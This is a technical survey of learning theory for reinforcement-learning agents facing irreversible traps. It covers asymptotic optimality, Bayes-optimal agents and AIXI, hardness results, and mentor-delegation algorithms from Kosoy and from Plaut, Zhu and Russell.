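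If the agent committed to a whole 29-step block, its value would drop at that moment, however rarely this happened. It can instead decide separately at each step t, choosing "down" with probability t^(−1/29). The probability of choosing it 29 times in a row is then about 1/t, so with probability 1 the agent completes infinitely many blocks. Its probability of exploring at any one step also tends to zero, although it falls to 0.1 only at step 10²⁹.

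Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, extend this idea to all computable environments, including random ones. Their agent, Inq, considers exploratory expeditions of every length and favors those it expects to learn more from. At each step it decides again whether to continue. Inq's prior over environments has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that with probability 1 Inq's value approaches the optimum in every computable environment if its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

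Thompson sampling also randomizes, but it follows each sampled hypothesis for a whole effective horizon. Leike gives an example in which the agent must take two unrewarded steps to find out whether a better reward has become available. After the first step, turning back would be better in the true environment, but the agent always takes the second. With γ = 0.99, its value is then at least 0.00495 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike's theorem shows only that the expected gap between its value and the optimum tends to zero. He leaves open whether the gap's average over time also tends to zero with probability 1.

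Agents that maximize expected reward under a prior over all computable environments fail for the opposite reason. Laurent Orseau showed that they eventually stop exploring, because they expect further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, and so they miss any later improvement.

### When the agent must try everything

Traps don't cause these failures, but an agent that avoids the failures by exploring forever runs into any traps there are. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They assume that the agent can't reach a state where it gets near-maximal reward forever, since it would then have nothing to gain from exploring. Under this assumption, any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible.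 An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recurring, recognizable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no means of destroying itself would have lost most of its power to act. The theorem applies to every event, so it doesn't depend on an exact definition of destruction.

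Suppose the lever permanently shuts down all three slot machines, the best of which pays 0.9. An agent that considers only the six original environments never pulls the lever and loses almost nothing. An agent that has to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must also allow for those in which the lever later starts to pay 1. It can always pull the lever while the machines are running, so by the theorem it eventually does so with probability 1. From then on it earns nothing, though it still counts as asymptotically optimal.

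## Does a Bayes-optimal agent learn every learnable class, and can its policy be computed?

An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to keep exploring, even when exploring may destroy it. A Bayes-optimal agent instead starts with a prior, which gives each environment in the class a probability, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior, so it explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

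For a countable class and growing horizons, if some family of policies learns the class, the Bayes-optimal policies also learn it under every prior that gives each environment a positive probability.

### The proof

Let the environments be μ₁, μ₂, … with prior weights w₁, w₂, …, all positive and adding up to 1. The average regret of a policy π under the prior is

R_T(π) = w₁·Reg_T(π, μ₁) + w₂·Reg_T(π, μ₂) + …

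Let β_T be the Bayes-optimal policy for horizon T. It has the highest average reward, and the best policy's reward in each environment is fixed, so β_T also has the lowest average regret.

Now suppose that some policies π_T learn the class.

1. The average regret of π_T per step tends to zero. For any ε > 0, finitely many of the environments have a total weight of at least 1 − ε. The others add at most ε to the average, because no policy loses more than 1 per step. In each of the finitely many, the loss per step is below ε once T is large enough, so the average is then below 2ε.
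2. The average regret of β_T is no higher than that of π_T, so it also tends to zero per step.
3. Regret is never negative, so no single term of the sum exceeds the whole sum. Hence Reg_T(β_T, μᵢ) ≤ R_T(β_T)/wᵢ.

Since wᵢ doesn't depend on T, β_T's loss per step tends to zero in every environment. The same proof works for discount factors approaching 1.

Hutter proved this theorem in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), and his 2005 book contains a version for discounted rewards. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) adapts the book's proof to an agent that maximizes its reward as a fraction of the best attainable reward.

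The agent doesn't need to know the policies π_T, or even that they exist. In the example where the label is in the hall and the buttons are in a room with no way out, entering at once is safe under both hypotheses. But if X and Y are equally likely, the Bayes-optimal agent reads the label first, because an agent that reads first loses 1 and an agent that enters without reading loses T/2 on average.

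The Bayes-optimal agent also learns about as fast as any other algorithm, up to the factor 1/wᵢ. Hutter applies the theorem to communicating Markov decision processes, using a comparison policy that acts at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then follows the policy that is optimal under its estimates. For a finite class, this shows that the Bayes-optimal agent's loss per step falls at least as fast as T^(−1/3). Comparing the agent with UCRL2 instead gives a regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

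### A prior weight of 0.001

The factor 1/wᵢ can make the bound useless at any particular horizon. Suppose the agent in the lamp example gives X a probability of 0.999 and Y 0.001, and has a horizon of 10,000 steps. If it presses A at once, its average regret is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 steps, or 0.001 per step. Dividing by the weight of Y gives a bound on its regret in Y of 1 per step, which every policy satisfies.

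The agent does lose that much in Y. Each flash of B makes Y 1.5 times as likely relative to X, and each flash of A reverses this, so B must lead by 18 flashes before Y is more likely than X. Suppose an agent watches until A leads by one flash or B leads by a wide margin. In X this takes about five steps. In Y there is a 1/3 chance that A never takes the lead, and watching then saves the agent from hell. Watching is therefore worthwhile only if a third of T/1,000 is more than about five steps, so the horizon T must exceed about 15,000 steps. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent presses A at once and earns nothing in Y.

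With a horizon of a million steps, watching 691 flashes keeps the regret to about 692 in either environment. The Bayes-optimal agent's average regret is no higher, so its regret in Y is at most 692,000, or 69 per cent of the horizon. At 100 million steps, the bound rises to 922,000, which is less than 1 per cent of the horizon.

In an infinite class, the weights must tend to zero, so at any given horizon the bound is useless for all but finitely many environments.

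### Fixed discounting

In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter remark that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments with positive prior weights. This is consistent with the theorem because their agents have a fixed discount factor.

Take the earlier pair of slot machines, one paying 0.5 and the other either always 0 or always 1, and suppose the agent gives the second possibility a probability of 0.001. If it tries the second machine once and then stays with the better one, its expected discounted reward per step is

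0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × γ × 0.5.

With γ = 0.99, this expected reward is about 0.4955, less than the 0.5 from the first machine, so the agent never tries the second machine and never finds out whether it gives 1. With γ = 0.9999 and the same prior, the expected reward is about 0.5005, so the agent tries the second machine on its first step. The theorem concerns discount factors that approach 1, and for any positive weight the agent will try the second machine once γ is close enough to 1.

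Hutter also proves a theorem about a single Bayes-optimal policy, judged by its discounted value from the current history. The theorem requires that, after the actions the Bayes-optimal agent has actually taken, some continuation comes arbitrarily close to the optimum in every environment as time passes. An agent with γ = 0.99 that has never tried the second machine doesn't meet this condition, because however much time has passed, testing the machine loses 0.005 if it pays nothing, and not testing loses 0.5 if it pays 1.

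If the effective horizon grows, the agent loses a smaller and smaller share of the remaining value by testing. With discount weights of 1/k², for example, it tries the second machine at about step 2,000.

The proof of this theorem divides by the current probability of the true environment, not by its prior weight. Misleading evidence can lower this probability, but Hutter shows that, with probability 1, it doesn't tend to zero. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of the prior weight is at most 1 in 100.

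### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments. This prior gives each environment a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal for this class. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau's 2010 proof that AIXI eventually stops exploring refuted this conjecture for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

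The theorem for growing horizons doesn't apply to AIXI, because the class of all computable environments contains the two-button pair and so is unlearnable. But this kind of failure can also occur without traps. An example uses the environments μ, μ₁, μ₂, … from the previous section, in which "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, except that in each μₖ a long enough run of "down" unlocks a permanent reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, testing "down" takes 29 steps. The test lowers the agent's value by 0.126 if it doesn't unlock the higher reward and raises it by 0.255 if it does.

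Suppose the agent gives μ a probability of 0.8 and shares the remaining 0.2 among the μₖ. Even if one test could unlock the reward in every μₖ, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 0.255 = 0.051 and the expected loss 0.8 × 0.126 = 0.101, so the agent never tests. In every μₖ, its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal.

This class is learnable, so a Bayes-optimal agent with the same prior learns it as the horizon grows. Over a million steps, a failed test loses 14.5 units of reward and a successful one can gain nearly 500,000.

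### Learning part of an unlearnable class

In an unlearnable class, a Bayes-optimal agent is not guaranteed sublinear regret. Hutter proves that its policy is still Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. In the two-button example, however, every policy is Pareto-optimal, because raising the probability of pressing A always helps in X and hurts in Y, so this guarantee does not distinguish the Bayes-optimal policy from any other.

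Kosoy has suggested grouping the hypotheses differently to get a more useful guarantee. Suppose one of the two buttons leads to a room with three slot machines, one paying 0.9 and the others 0.2, and the other button leads to hell. The agent doesn't know which button is good or which machine is best, so it has six hypotheses, which it considers equally likely. The class is unlearnable because of the buttons.

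Merging the hypotheses that differ only in the buttons leaves three, one for each possible best machine. In each of them, a press leads to the room with probability 1/2. This class is learnable. If the agent reaches the room, it tries each machine once and stays with the best, so its regret is at most half of 1.4, or 0.7.

Merging doesn't change the Bayes-optimal policy, because the policy depends only on the overall probabilities of the histories. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent learns which machine is best, although it can't learn which button is good without risking its future. Kosoy expects that an unlearnable prior will typically have many such groupings, each representing information the agent can learn.

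### How hard it is to find the policy

The theorem takes the Bayes-optimal policy as given, but computing it can be very hard because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn. With N deterministic hypotheses, what it has learned is captured by the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, so there may be up to 2^N sets to plan for in each state. That is about 1,000 for ten hypotheses and 10³⁰ for a hundred.

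Without traps, the agent can avoid most of this planning. In the post *computational complexity of rl with traps*, Kosoy notes that posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimal performance in the long run, and takes polynomial time if the prior is an explicit list of Markov decision processes. With traps, posterior sampling fails because it is almost certain to enter every trap eventually.

Kosoy originally left open whether some other fast algorithm could approach Bayes-optimality when there are traps. She later added that an answer to her question had more or less settled it. Even for deterministic hypotheses, she reports, it is NP-hard to get closer to the optimum than some constant divided by the number of hypotheses. (Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for any NP-hard problem.) She links to the answer but doesn't reproduce the proof. She also claims, without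 proof, that it is NP-hard to check whether a prior is learnable, which is why she is interested in conditions that are quick to check, such as the expanding safety envelope.

A short construction based on satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem, proves both hardness claims. There are n switches and m clauses. Each clause lists conditions such as "switch 3 is up" or "switch 5 is down", and a setting of the switches satisfies the clause if at least one of these conditions holds. The problem is to determine whether some setting satisfies all the clauses.

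In the corresponding learning problem, the agent walks through n rooms and sets one switch in each. There is one hypothesis for each clause. Under hypothesis j, the agent goes to heaven as soon as one of its switches satisfies clause j, and to hell if it leaves the last room without satisfying that clause. Every hypothesis is a deterministic process whose n + 2 states are the rooms, heaven and hell.

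Until the agent reaches heaven or hell, it sees only the next room, whichever hypothesis is true. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to a single setting of all the switches, and it reaches heaven under hypothesis j exactly when that setting satisfies clause j.

If some setting satisfies all the clauses, an agent that uses it has a regret of at most n under every hypothesis, so the class is learnable. Otherwise, every setting fails at least one clause, so with equal prior weights any policy has an average regret of at least (T − n)/m, and the class is unlearnable. A fast test for learnability would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. A fast algorithm that always came within 1/(2m) of the highest average reward per step over a long horizon would also solve it, because one could check whether its policy reached heaven under every hypothesis.

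For example, take three switches and eight clauses, each ruling out a different one of the eight possible settings. Every setting fails exactly one clause, so the average loss is close to 1/8 per step over a long horizon. If we remove any one of the eight hypotheses, the remaining seven are learnable together.

A theorem by Johan Håstad gives a stronger bound for this family of problems. If every clause has three conditions on different switches, an agent that sets its switches at random satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Håstad proved that satisfying a noticeably larger fraction of the clauses is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies them all. So unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 7/8 of the Bayes-optimal reward here.

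Kosoy hopes for a similar pair of bounds for Bayesian planning in general. She wants an algorithm that guarantees a certain share of the Bayes-optimal reward, and a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more. She also wants the algorithm to approach the Bayes-optimal reward when there are no traps, and to lose only a little when the traps are small.

Whether this is possible may depend on how hard the problem is. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether Bayesian planning is harder than the problems in NP. If it is, such bounds seem less likely. *POMDP*, a list of hard problems, covers planning when the agent can't see the full state. It classifies exact planning over a polynomial horizon as NP-complete if the process is deterministic and PSPACE-complete if it is stochastic. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder. Planning under a list of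 hypotheses is a special case in which the hidden part of the state is which hypothesis is true.

### A bandit problem that set theory doesn't settle

Hanneke and Yang, in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (2023), prove that for some classes, learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. This differs from an NP-hard problem, which a slow algorithm can still solve. Their result concerns bandits, which have no traps.

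In one bandit model, each arm always gives the same reward, and the agent knows a set of possible reward functions. The set is learnable if, for each ε > 0, some fixed number of pulls is enough to find an arm within ε of the best possible reward on average, whichever function is true. With one arm for each real number, one can construct a set that is learnable under some additional axioms consistent with ZFC and not learnable under others.

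The proof builds on EMX, an earlier problem whose learnability is undecidable. In EMX, the learner sees independent samples from an unknown distribution and has to pick, from a given family of sets, one with nearly the highest probability. Hanneke and Yang design a bandit in which each set has an arm that gives a higher reward the more probable the set is. The agent can also pick an arm at random from a second group and convert its reward into something very close to a random sample from the distribution. A good bandit learner then yields a good EMX learner and vice versa, so the bandit problem's learnability is undecidable too.

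They also prove that a set is learnable in their sense exactly when some algorithm has sublinear regret with the same bound for every reward function. This is stricter than this report's definition of learnability, which lets the loss vanish at a different speed in each environment. The result therefore doesn't show that learnability in the weaker sense can be undecidable.

It also depends on having infinitely many arms. With finitely many, the agent can try each arm once and then keep choosing the best one, so every set of reward functions is learnable.

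Hanneke and Yang conclude that a simple and complete criterion for bandit learnability is probably impossible, and recommend looking for criteria for particular families. They give one for the case where rewards are always 0 or 1.

### An agent that studies its own prior

Kosoy has sketched an agent that might cope with a prior that is both unlearnable and intractable. The agent can't compute the best policy, but it can often easily compute the probability of each next observation given any history, real or imagined. When the prior covers only a short list of Markov decision processes, this takes only Bayes' rule.

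The agent treats this calculation as a program it can run and study. It makes up histories, computes what its prior predicts after each one, and looks for a simpler description of the results, which Kosoy calls a metahypothesis. A metahypothesis may be a small model with finitely many states that leaves some probabilities unspecified, and it may include a list of actions that do no long-term harm.

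The agent then has two learning problems:

- To find a good metahypothesis, it experiments on its own predictions. It can take fatal actions as often as it likes, because it takes them only in simulation.
- To act in the world, it uses the metahypothesis in place of the full prior. If the metahypothesis describes a learnable class, ordinary learning algorithms can handle this part.

In the example with the label in the hall, the agent could simulate a thousand lives. It would end up in hell in about half of the lives where it entered the room without reading the label. Where it read the label first, it could always choose the right button. A model with two states, "label read" and "label not read", would then be enough for the agent to decide when to enter.

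In the simplest version, the agent finishes its simulations before its first real action. Kosoy thinks it is more realistic for the agent to keep simulating while it acts, starting each simulation from its actual history. If the agent's beliefs come to have a simple, learnable description, the agent can use that description from then on, even if its original prior had no such description.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes that running most programs has no irreversible harmful effects in the outside world. Kosoy has no theorem about how well such an agent would do, and the hardness results show that it can't always find a nearly optimal policy quickly. With 50 switches there are about 10¹⁵ settings, so the agent couldn't try them all even in simulation and would have to find some regularity in the clauses, which may not have any.

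Simulation also can't supply information that the prior lacks. In the original two-button problem, if the agent considers X and Y equally likely, its simulations will show that each button leads to hell half the time, which it already knew.

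## Can a mentor make an unlearnable class learnable?

An agent that can't gather evidence safely may still be able to ask someone who knows the environment. In the two-button problem, suppose the agent can let a mentor press a button for it, and the mentor presses A in X and B in Y. If the agent delegates, it ends up in heaven and has no regret in either environment.

Strictly speaking, the original class is still unlearnable. Adding a mentor creates a different class, in which the agent can also delegate to the mentor and observe the mentor's choice. Each hypothesis in this new class describes both an environment and how the mentor behaves in it, such as "X, and the mentor presses A". The mentor's choices are therefore evidence about the environment, as the lamp's flashes were.

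Whether a mentor helps depends on which combinations the class contains. Suppose it contains "X, and the mentor presses B" and "Y, and the mentor presses B". The mentor behaves the same way in both, so delegating is just another way of pressing B. Any policy's regrets in the two environments again add up to T, so the class is unlearnable. As with the red light above the buttons, the agent must already know something about how the mentor's choices relate to the environment.

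### What Kosoy's mentor has to do

Kosoy calls this setting delegative reinforcement learning. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the mentor (an "advisor" in her terms) chooses at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. She calls a mentor ε-sane if two conditions hold in every state:

1. The mentor takes only safe actions.
2. The mentor takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability greater than ε.

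A mentor can meet both conditions and still get little reward. In a bandit every action is safe, so even a mentor who picks arms at random is ε-sane if ε is less than one divided by the number of arms. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do no better than choosing arms at random.

For example, in the earlier class, one button leads to hell and the other to a room with three slot machines (paying 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2). Suppose the mentor knows which button is good but picks machines at random. An agent that always delegates gets into the room and then earns 0.43 per step on average, so its regret is linear. If it delegates only the button press, it learns from the mentor which button is safe, then tries the machines itself and soon earns 0.9 per step by using the rewards to find the best one.

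### When the agent delegates

Let T be the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Kosoy's algorithm starts with N equally likely hypotheses and divides time into intervals of about T^(1/4) steps.

1. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis by posterior sampling and intends to follow a best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take this action in this state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it takes the action. Otherwise, it delegates.
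3. It updates its probabilities using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η of about T^(−1/4).
4. If it has discarded the hypothesis it was following, it takes actions that pass the same check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

The check works because an ε-sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap. An action is therefore safe under every remaining hypothesis if the mentor might take it under each of them. This lets the agent sample hypotheses much as it could in a mutually safe class, and it delegates to the mentor whenever it is unsure that its next action is safe.

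In the room example, the agent begins with six hypotheses. Whichever button it intends to press, the mentor would never press it under three of them, so the agent delegates. The mentor's press rules out either those three or the other three. Inside the room, the mentor might use any machine under every remaining hypothesis, so the agent never delegates again. With a horizon of 100 million steps and intervals of 100 steps, the agent wastes at most two intervals on poor machines and loses at most 140 in reward.

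Each delegation also makes later ones less likely to be needed. When the agent delegates because its intended action failed the check, the mentor would take that action with probability above ε under at least one hypothesis of probability η or more, and with probability zero under another. Kosoy shows that the mentor's choice reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by an amount of order ηε on average. The initial entropy is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order (ln N)/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300, up to a constant factor.

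### Regret of order T^(3/4)

Write m for the length of an interval, K for the number of actions, and t for a number that measures how much reward a non-fatal error can lose. Kosoy proves that the regret per step, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most a constant times

ηN + t/m + √(m ln N/(ηT)) + (m ln N/(η²T))·(1/ε + K).

The first term covers the chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis. The second covers the reward the agent may lose by ending each interval in a worse state than the best policy would reach. The third covers the loss from following false hypotheses, and the fourth covers the loss from delegating to a mentor who may not choose the best action.

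A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but also makes it delegate more often and keep false hypotheses longer. Longer intervals reduce the second term and increase the last two. With m = T^(1/4) and η = T^(−1/4), all four terms are of order T^(−1/4), so total regret is of order T^(3/4). The number of delegations is typically of order T^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the loss per step falls by a factor of ten and the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

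The class is therefore learnable, though the bound is useful only at very long horizons. For each single hypothesis, the bound on the loss per step contains the factor

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + K) · (t + 1))^(1/4).

For ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and two actions, this is at least 72. Even if the unspecified constant in front were 1, the horizon would have to exceed 2.7 × 10¹⁵ steps before the bound fell below 0.01.

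Some risk of ruin also remains at every finite horizon. The agent discards the true hypothesis with probability at most η(N − 1), which is 9 per cent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01. If it does, it may judge a fatal action to be safe. Kosoy accepts this risk because the agent would otherwise have to delegate to the mentor over every remote possibility.

The theorem covers finite classes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a 2017 post in which Kosoy introduced the setting, states a corollary on the learnability of countable classes.

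The mentor also makes the computation easier. Unlike a Bayes-optimal agent, Kosoy's agent only needs to find the best policy for each hypothesis separately. In the earlier example with switches and clauses, the agent doesn't have to look for a setting that satisfies all the clauses at once, because a mentor who knows which clause matters can satisfy that one.

### Mentors who favor better actions

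Kosoy had previously studied a harder problem with a more capable mentor. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can't observe its rewards, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. The mentor knows the environment and the reward function, and must be approximately rational: it must be most likely to take the best action, and less likely to take other actions the more value they lose.

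A "soft maximizer" meets this condition. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the largest share of a lifetime's full reward still attainable after that action. β measures how rational the mentor is, and the theorem requires it to grow faster than T^(2/3). For T = 1 million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, and with β at that level, an action that forfeits half a lifetime's reward is e^5000 times less likely than the best one. Such a mentor can fall into a trap, but the probability is negligible.

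A reader's comment on the essay explains the exponent 2/3. The agent acts alone when it expects an action to lose less than T^(−1/3)/β of its lifetime reward, and delegates otherwise. Over T steps, acting alone loses at most about T^(2/3)/β. The agent delegates at most about T^(2/3) times, and each delegation loses about 1/β because the mentor is imperfect, so delegating also loses at most about T^(2/3)/β. For this loss to vanish as T grows, β has to grow faster than T^(2/3).

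Kosoy also considers a mentor who doesn't know the environment and has only beliefs about it. If the agent assumes that these beliefs are calibrated, meaning that events the mentor considers 10 per cent likely happen 10 per cent of the time, it learns to do as well as a Bayes-optimal agent with the mentor's beliefs. In the two-button problem, a mentor who thinks X nine times as likely as Y would press A. The agent learns to do the same and goes to hell one time in ten. Because the agent takes the same risk as the mentor would, it is no longer guaranteed low regret in each environment separately. However, if the mentor's beliefs cover only a learnable class, the agent learns that class.

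### A mentor who tosses a coin

The weaker condition of ε-sanity is enough when there are finitely many states, but not in general environments. Kosoy constructed a counterexample with three actions, a, b and c.

The agent can take a or b any number of times before it commits by taking c. If it commits at step τ, it can receive rewards only from step τ to step 2τ. In the first environment, the probability of a reward of 1 at each of these steps is the fraction of actions before the commitment that were a, and in the second, it is the fraction that were b. The agent's actions after committing have no effect.

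With a horizon of T steps, the best policy for the first environment takes action a until step T/2 and then commits, which earns about T/2. The best policy for the second does the same with b. Suppose the mentor picks a or b by a fair coin toss at each step and commits at the right time.

This mentor seems sane. At every step before the commitment, it takes the best action with probability 1/2. A wrong choice lowers the reward rate by 1/τ for τ steps, so it loses one unit of reward, no more than a wrong pull on a slot machine. But before the commitment, the mentor's behavior and everything else the agent can observe are the same in both environments.

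If an agent commits at step τ, its average total rewards in the two environments add up to min(τ, T − τ), whatever mixture of a and b it used. This sum is at most T/2, while the two best policies earn T between them. The two regrets therefore add up to at least T/2, so the larger one is at least T/4, or 1/4 per step. Always delegating to the mentor loses about 1/4 per step in the worst case. The class is unlearnable even though the mentor never makes a serious mistake at any single step.

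On a slot machine, a wrong choice affects the next reward, so the agent can correct it. But here the agent can't see the small losses as they accumulate, and by the time the rewards come, it can no longer act on them. The environment also needs infinitely many states to count the actions, so the example doesn't contradict Kosoy's theorem.

A soft maximizer would favour the right action slightly rather than toss a fair coin. Let T be 1 million and β be 100,000, ten times T^(2/3). One wrong choice loses a millionth of the lifetime's full reward, so the mentor takes the right action e^0.1 times as often as the wrong one, or 52.5 per cent of the time. If the agent knows that the mentor favours the right action, Hoeffding's inequality shows that it can identify that action with an error probability of 1 in 10,000 after about 7,400 delegations. The mentor makes about 3,500 wrong choices during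 that time, which is a small loss compared with the 500,000 the best policy earns.

Kosoy has considered adding a condition to rule out losses that are small but distant in time, though she fears it might be too strict. She expects the theory to extend to at least some environments the agent can only partly observe, such as those with finitely many hidden states.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

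With finitely many states, an agent that lives long enough can see what the mentor does in every state that matters. If the same situation never occurs twice, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to others. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies when an agent can do this without constant supervision.

In this model, the agent receives an input at each step and chooses an action, which has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving all T steps. The agent can ask the mentor what to do, but it never observes the probabilities. To succeed, its total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help must both approach zero as T grows.

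The "local generalization" assumption is that the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. Using the advice on the other input changes the probability of survival by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Earlier methods for exploring without a mentor used a similar limit but required the agent to know L, whereas here L must exist but the agent doesn't need to know it.

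Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent either keeps asking for help on a fixed share of its steps or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. An earlier version of the paper (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes the construction behind the proof. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range divided into many short sections, each with its own right action. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a section but harmless at the boundaries, so the right action can change there without violating local generalization. Asking for help in one section gives no information about the others.

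Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks for help at most 1,000 times in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections get no query, and the agent has to guess there. It takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to survive.

The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that isn't too rich. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use two standard measures of richness, stated here for two possible actions:

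- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of actions.
- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an adversary can force on the best learner, if the learner finds out the right action after each guess.

The positive result holds if the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", which means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. These are the usual conditions for learning from corrections when no mistake is fatal. For example, the class of policies that take one action below some cutoff and the other above it has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can always choose the next input inside the range where the cutoff may still lie.

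The algorithm runs an ordinary learner that predicts the mentor's action and checks a random sample of its predictions. The agent acts on a prediction only if the mentor chose the same action for an input within a certain distance of the current one. Otherwise, it asks for help. The learner limits the number of errors, and the distance rule limits the damage from each one.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

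An agent can avoid catastrophe and still perform poorly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets.

Let n be the number of dimensions in the description of a state. Plaut and colleagues set the distance at which the agent asks for help to T^(−1/(n+1)). The learner then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) errors, up to logarithmic and constant factors. Each error adds at most L·T^(−1/(n+1)) to the total risk, so the total is about L·T^(−1/(2n+2)). With n = 1, L = 1 and a horizon of T = 100 million steps, the learner makes about 100 errors, each adding a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 0.01.

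The same algorithm works for reward as well as risk. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state. An error makes the agent's future differ from the mentor's with at most a small probability, and if it does, the agent can lose at most its remaining reward. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total risk, or 1 million in the example. Plaut and colleagues prove this by splitting regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches.

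The regret and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again up to logarithmic and constant factors. The exponent approaches 1 as n increases, because the agent needs far more queries to cover a space with many dimensions:

| Dimensions n | Growth of regret and queries | Share of a million steps | Horizon at which the share is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3% | 10⁸ |
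| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the need for queries.

Regret here is measured against the mentor, starting from the same state, not against the best policy for the environment. If the mentor presses the fatal button, an agent that presses it too has no regret by this standard. If the mentor always uses a slot machine that pays 0.2, the agent learns to do the same, even if the next machine pays 0.9. The algorithm never uses the rewards, so the agent can do better than the mentor only by chance. The theorem gives sublinear regret in the usual sense only if the mentor's own regret is sublinear. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, but her theorem requires a finite list of hypotheses and a mentor who sometimes takes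 the best action.

The agent must also be able to judge which situations are similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly at 3 mm, a description that treated the two spots as close together would violate the assumption. The agent doesn't need to know the right description, but it has to compute distances under that description without error. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

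Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every error. Plaut, Zhu and Russell showed that it cannot guarantee this without constantly querying the mentor, even for a class with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

### How competent does the mentor have to be?

Kosoy's first condition allows no exceptions, because her agent treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it, however rarely. If a mentor presses the fatal button one time in a thousand, the agent counts pressing it as safe and may do so deliberately. The theorem excludes such mentors by assumption, but human mentors do make fatal mistakes.

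*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges that the requirement is unrealistic for humans. The requirement also makes the theory unsuitable for agents meant to prevent catastrophes, since the mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe alone. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a later variant in which the agent can handle catastrophes that the mentor could not.

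The 2017 post relaxes the condition for "corrupt" states, in which neither the mentor nor the reward signal is reliable any more, for example because someone has tampered with them. The mentor has to behave sanely only in the other states, which includes staying out of the corrupt ones. The agent then learns from the mentor's choices to avoid corruption, as it would any other trap.

In the 2018 discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a critic asked why anyone should assume that such a mentor exists, since the mentor would have to understand much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world, to know which actions are catastrophic. Kosoy thought the difficulty was that a mentor who acts sanely alone may not do so when sharing control with an agent. A mentor who takes over halfway through a plan doesn't know the thinking behind the earlier steps, even if the mentor might have taken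 each one.

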